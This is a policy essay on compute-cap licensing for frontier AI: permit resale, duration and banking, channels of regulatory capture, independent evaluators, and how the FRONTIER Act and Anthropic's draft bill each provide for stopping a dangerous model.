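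If D can resell its permit, though, it might sell it to B for $7 billion and make $5 billion without training anything. This would restore the lost value but defeat the purpose of the reservation. Bornstein and Bedi present the sale of spare allowances as a way for small, efficient companies to stay in business. The money would help them, but a start-up that relies on selling its permits to larger rivals does little to compete with them. A ban on resale would prevent this but could leave a permit idle if D ran out of money. Letting D sell only to other small developers is a reasonable compromise, as long as some of them want to buy.

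Every rule of this kind also needs a definition of "small", and companies near the threshold will arrange their affairs to qualify. It is also unclear how many developers there should be. More competitors mean lower prices and less private power, but a regulator can inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty, and a close race may tempt all of them to take less care.

### Resale, duration and banking

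Developers can resell permits when circumstances change. If B's new method fails a month after the auction, B can sell its permit to C instead of wasting it. The buyer has to pass the same safety check, and under a system like Christoph's the regulator would have to apply the buyer's multiplier, not the seller's. Otherwise a developer with excellent safeguards could buy permits cheaply for a reckless one.

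Officials can also grant or delay approval of a sale as a favour. That favour would be less valuable if the regulator kept a list of qualified developers and let them trade with each other without further approval. A public exchange would show the price. It might also make developers less reluctant to sell to competitors by concealing the buyer's identity, although with only five possible buyers, the seller could probably guess. If developers had to auction unused permits before they expired, they could not choose the buyer.

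How long a permit lasts affects who will invest and who will lobby. A data centre takes years to plan, and a company may not build one if its permits run out after twelve months. Long permits give more certainty and require fewer contests, but each contest is for a larger prize. A permit worth $1 billion a year is worth $10 billion over ten years, ignoring interest, so developers would compete about as hard for one ten-year permit as for ten one-year permits combined. Frequent renewals, however, give officials regular opportunities to ask for something in return.

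Long-term permits would be particularly awkward for AI because the government is likely to learn that it set the cap wrongly. If it has sold fixed amounts of compute for ten years, it can tighten the cap only by buying some back or breaking its promise. Selling a percentage of each year's cap would avoid that, because every holder's amount would shrink automatically with the cap. Holders would oppose a cut if they needed the compute, or welcome it if they expected the price to rise by more than their amounts fell. A government could also sell each year's permits in stages, say half of them three years ahead and the rest in the year itself. Developers could plan around the first half, and the government could still adjust the second.

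Banking means saving unused permits for a later year. Bornstein and Bedi allow it, but their mathematical model covers only one year and so leaves out its effects. Banking works well for carbon dioxide because a tonne emitted in 2030 does roughly the same harm as a tonne emitted in 2027. But if the danger from training compute comes from the largest run, or from a sudden jump in capability, a developer that saves its permits for three years and uses them all at once could do more harm than three smaller runs would have. The developer would stay within the cap on total compute while carrying out the kind of run the cap was meant to prevent.

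Developers would have good reasons to save permits, because each operation achieves more as algorithms improve and because they may expect the government to tighten the cap later. If the cap was too generous in its first year, saved permits would keep it too loose for several more. A government could let permits expire after a year or two, or limit how many a company may carry forward. It could also limit the size of any single run, however many permits the developer holds. But if it banned saving outright, a developer with permits about to expire might start a run before it was ready, or before anyone had finished checking it.

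## Who decides on a compute licence, and under what checks

However a government allocates compute licences, somebody has to judge whether a developer is safe, or whether two companies are really one. Developers will try to influence those judgements. Some of what they say will be useful, so the law should let them speak to officials, but it can limit what a friendly official can do for them and make favours easier to notice.

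### How AI companies influence policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), report on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each saw a list of ways in which companies influence policy and picked out the ones that mattered most at the time. The right-hand column below adds a check that a licensing law could apply to each:

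| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks and tests people discuss | 15 | Criteria fixed in statute |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 | A public log of contacts with applicants |
| Funding academic research | 10 | Disclosure of who pays outside experts |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 | Evaluators the applicant doesn't choose |
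| The status of executives and engineers | 7 | Written reasons for each decision |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Published data on approvals and refusals |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Disclosure, and appeal to a court |
| Deliberate delay | 1 | Deadlines |

These counts show what the experts had noticed, which may not be what works best. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules than about rules that keep newcomers out, a subject that came up in only three interviews. One economist thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered for "billion-dollar training runs", because the cost already excludes nearly everyone. But under a compute cap, a company that could afford such a run could be refused a licence.

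### Criteria, deadlines and reasons

A company that helps choose the safety test may not need to influence the result. Interviewees described companies promoting their own safety policies as a model for regulation and preferring to argue about technical details, which officials understand less well than the companies do. If the legislature decides beforehand which dangers are unacceptable, applicants cannot renegotiate that question case by case.

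A criterion written into law can still leave almost everything to judgement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have outside assessors decide whether the largest developers' precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster has an expected harm of $50 billion. If two companies had equally dangerous models of this kind, a large one that forecast $100 billion in benefits would pass and a smaller one that forecast $10 billion would fail. The developer would probably supply most of the evidence for the forecast.

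Deadlines stop officials from taking payment for faster decisions or refusing an application by ignoring it. But the law must specify what happens when a deadline passes without a decision. If the application is then approved automatically, an understaffed office will license runs that nobody has examined, and applicants can take advantage by submitting more documents than the office can read. Automatic refusal would let an official reject a developer without giving a reason. It would be safer to let the applicant ask a court to order a decision, and to pause the deadline while the applicant owes the office information.

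Publishing approval data works well as a check on favouritism when there are thousands of decisions, as with the American tariff exemptions, but a compute licensing office might make six a year. If an honest office approves half of its applicants, a developer's record of three approvals in three applications is weak evidence of favouritism, because it would happen by chance one time in eight.

Written reasons are more useful than approval rates because they would let an outsider see whether the office rejected one developer for a fault that it excused in another. Some details would have to stay secret, since a published account of a developer's security weaknesses would help thieves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could black out such details in a published order but would have to justify doing so. A licensing law would also need to require reasons for approvals, because a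 favoured applicant will not complain if it is approved without any.

### Meetings and public comments

AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* points to the binding rules on contacts between government and industry that campaigners against the tobacco and oil industries have called for. The simplest such rule would require a public log of meetings. The European Commission already registers its senior members' meetings. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited that register as showing that 77 per cent of the Commission's 2023 meetings on AI were with industry.

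A contact log doesn't show what the participants discussed or whether it changed anyone's mind. Some contacts would also move to dinners and trade associations, so the log would have to include informal meetings and people who speak on an applicant's behalf. Even an incomplete log would help. Chinese buyers' edits to the draft terms for American chip licences reached officials privately, through Nvidia, and the public learned of them months later from testimony.

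Formal public comments are already open to inspection. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources.

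Companies may still have considerable influence. Tran and colleagues counted sources, but a company's most persuasive evidence may be a fact about its own model that it can't cite a source for. They also did not measure whether agencies followed the comments. They cite work by Susan Yackee and co-authors, who found that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. If companies' influence comes mainly from private conversations, a licensing office could protect itself by requiring applicants to put their arguments on the public record, where universities and civil society groups can answer them.

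### Jobs after government

The experts disagreed about how much it matters that people move between government and the AI industry. Some thought it would matter more once there were rules to enforce, because whoever wrote the first ones would be highly sought after. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) measured what a connection is worth to American lobbyists who had worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year. If clients had been paying only for knowledge of how Congress works, revenue should not have fallen when the senator left. The study measures what clients pay for access, but not what they get from it.

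Patent examiners are closer to licensing officials. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. An official who reviews training runs could have the same reason to be generous, even if no one has mentioned a job.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, but frontier AI has so few developers that this would shut former officials out of most of the industry. Engineers who had to wait two years would give up very large salaries, so fewer would join the agency, and it would depend more on what developers told it. The government could pay former officials during the waiting period. That would be expensive per person, but a licensing office might employ only a few dozen specialists, and the licences they decided on could be worth billions.

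### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

An agency with few specialists will rely on outside evaluators. The best evidence on how to pay them comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions for the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

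Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Factories responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

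The experiment shows that an auditor's honesty depends heavily on who hires her. Because it introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, it cannot show which of them made the difference.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would have to choose and retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report on the developer's precautions at least every six months. The department would write the rules on these verifiers' conflicts of interest. For a separate annual audit, the bill itself forbids payment that depends on the result. A draft bill from the AI developer Anthropic has a similar ban for evaluators, according to CNA, which cites a Politico report.

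A ban on payment by results does not remove a verifier's most important financial incentive, which is to have its contract renewed. If a verifier makes $10 million a year from one developer and expects to keep the work for five years, a critical report could cost it $50 million, even though none of its fees depend on the outcome.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence for poor work. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that this threat and the need for a good reputation will keep verifiers rigorous, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But a developer may not want a strict one either. If a verifier would gain $50 million from a lenient report that has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered, the threat of losing its licence will outweigh that gain only if the licence is worth more than $500 million.

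Repeat checks would raise the chance of discovering a biased verifier. The bill lets officials order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, but it doesn't require a different verifier to do it. Repeating an AI assessment is also harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney, because two competent evaluators may disagree about a model without either being biased.

Congress could copy the Gujarat arrangement fairly easily. The FRONTIER Act already charges developers a fee to cover the cost of a register, and a larger fee could pay for verifiers whom the department assigns. Each new verifier would need time to learn how a developer works, and would be another group of outsiders with access to its secrets. Assigning each verifier to a developer for two or three years would reduce both the time spent learning and the number of outsiders with access.

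### Two bills on stopping a dangerous model

Neither bill would license training runs or cap compute. The nearest the FRONTIER Act comes is a rule that a large developer may not develop a frontier model without registering and paying a fee, and officials have no power to refuse a proper registration. But both bills set out who may stop a model, which raises many of the same questions as refusing a licence:

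| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that need regular outside evaluation | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Evaluators | Licensed by the Commerce Department | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Time to report an imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
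| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |

The size limits for Anthropic's draft come from the policy framework behind it, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could halt a model immediately with a provisional order. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary could choose an official to run the hearing, but the government would have to justify the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The secretary could then replace it with a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable only with a new finding of danger. A developer could challenge a final order in court, but usually not a provisional one.

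A developer that earns $50 million a day from a model could therefore lose $2.25 billion before a judge considered its case, so it would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the secretary. Anthropic's draft avoids this by requiring a judge's approval first. That could delay the response when a model has already escaped its developer's control, though federal judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours.

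Court review protects developers from unfair refusals much better than it protects the public from unfair approvals. A developer that loses billions will sue, but the people an unsafe model might harm usually don't know they are at risk. If only refusals can end up in court, officials will find it easier to approve. Under both bills, no other federal agency could stop a model on these grounds if the Commerce Department did nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to tell Congress about every order he issues, but not about the warnings he ignores. It does let state attorneys general request verifiers' reports and sue developers for some violations, so states could still act against a developer with a friend at the department.

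Anthropic would be subject to the bill it wrote. Its draft would prevent the government from suspending a model by executive action alone, as the government did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. It would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and require evaluations of companies too small to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. Those evaluations might make models safer or raise costs for Anthropic's smaller rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to do it too. These interests don't make judicial approval a bad idea, but Congress should ask people with no stake in the bill to examine it.

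Neither bill is close to passing. In November 2026, Baker Botts described Anthropic's bill as an early, private draft. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that Anthropic would not say how widely it had pitched the bill or how lawmakers had received it. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two committees on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. No hearing appears to have taken place. If the bill lapses in January, its sponsors will have to start again with a committee that Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is likely to chair, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm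 Elections*.

### The case for discretion

AI may change too quickly for fixed rules to keep up. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many compute thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. The FRONTIER Act counts such training towards its threshold, but a bill drafted two years earlier might not have. Companies also learn to get round fixed rules, for example by splitting a training run into parts, which an official with discretion can treat as one run.

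Secret information is another reason to give officials discretion. An intelligence agency may know that spies have broken into a developer's network, and officials can't write that into a published criterion. Appeals make such information harder to use. In a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to show the developer everything he had relied on, so he might leave out intelligence he wanted to protect. A judge could instead read secret evidence in private, but the developer would then have no chance to correct it.

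The same conditions make officials easier to influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulators are most prone to capture where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Ball adds that a central regulator is a poor choice for political as well as practical reasons, because pressure groups would focus their efforts on it.

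Companies lobby over fixed rules too. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act so that it covered fewer models. The FRONTIER Act could invite similar lobbying, because it lets officials raise its thresholds, which would exempt companies, but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the department's rule-making power as narrow, but an exemption could still be worth a lot to a company near the threshold. The bill does at least require officials to publish their reasoning and wait 180 days before a change takes effect.

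The arguments for discretion apply to judging whether a training run is safe. They are much weaker for choosing between developers that have all passed the safety review, because that choice rarely depends on secret intelligence or very recent research. An official who needs wide discretion to judge safety therefore doesn't need it to allocate scarce permits, which could be done by auction or lottery.

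### Private certification

Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, instead of relying on a central regulator. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If one body was slow or captured, developers could go to another.

Nobody would need permission to train, so there would be no scarce licence to compete for. The legal protection could still be very valuable, and a developer would get it most easily from the least demanding body. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it. But the government would have to enforce them by deciding which bodies to authorise and which to shut down, so companies would have a reason to lobby whoever made those decisions. Under a compute cap, private bodies could only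 check who was fit to hold a permit, and somebody else would have to set the total.

Supporters of private verification have some ties to one another. Ball was a fellow of the Foundation for American Innovation and of Fathom, the non-profit that developed the model of independent verification for AI. Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act, which applies a compulsory version of that model to the largest developers. But Fathom (2026) also wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

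The government could also do the testing itself. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out principles for AI legislation in October that include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Government testers do not depend on clients, but they may have to please a minister, and companies can hire them away. The Foundation for American Innovation wants strong federal measurement as well as private verifiers. Using both would make it easier to notice when one is too lenient.

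### An expiry date for the licensing power

Congress could make the whole licensing power lapse after, say, five years unless it voted for renewal. A cap suited to today's AI may no longer make sense by then, and a licensing office that has become useless or captured is unlikely to propose its own abolition. The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on emergency orders but not on the power to issue them.

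An expiry date would also change who has to lobby. Companies that profit from a cap would have to win a vote to keep it, rather than just prevent a vote to repeal it. But opponents of a useful safety rule could get rid of it just by delaying the renewal vote, which is easy in a divided Congress. The law could reduce that risk by keeping the safety conditions on existing licences in force after the power to issue new ones lapses. It could also require an independent review a year before the deadline, so that Congress would not have to rely on the licensing office and licence holders to learn how well the system had worked.
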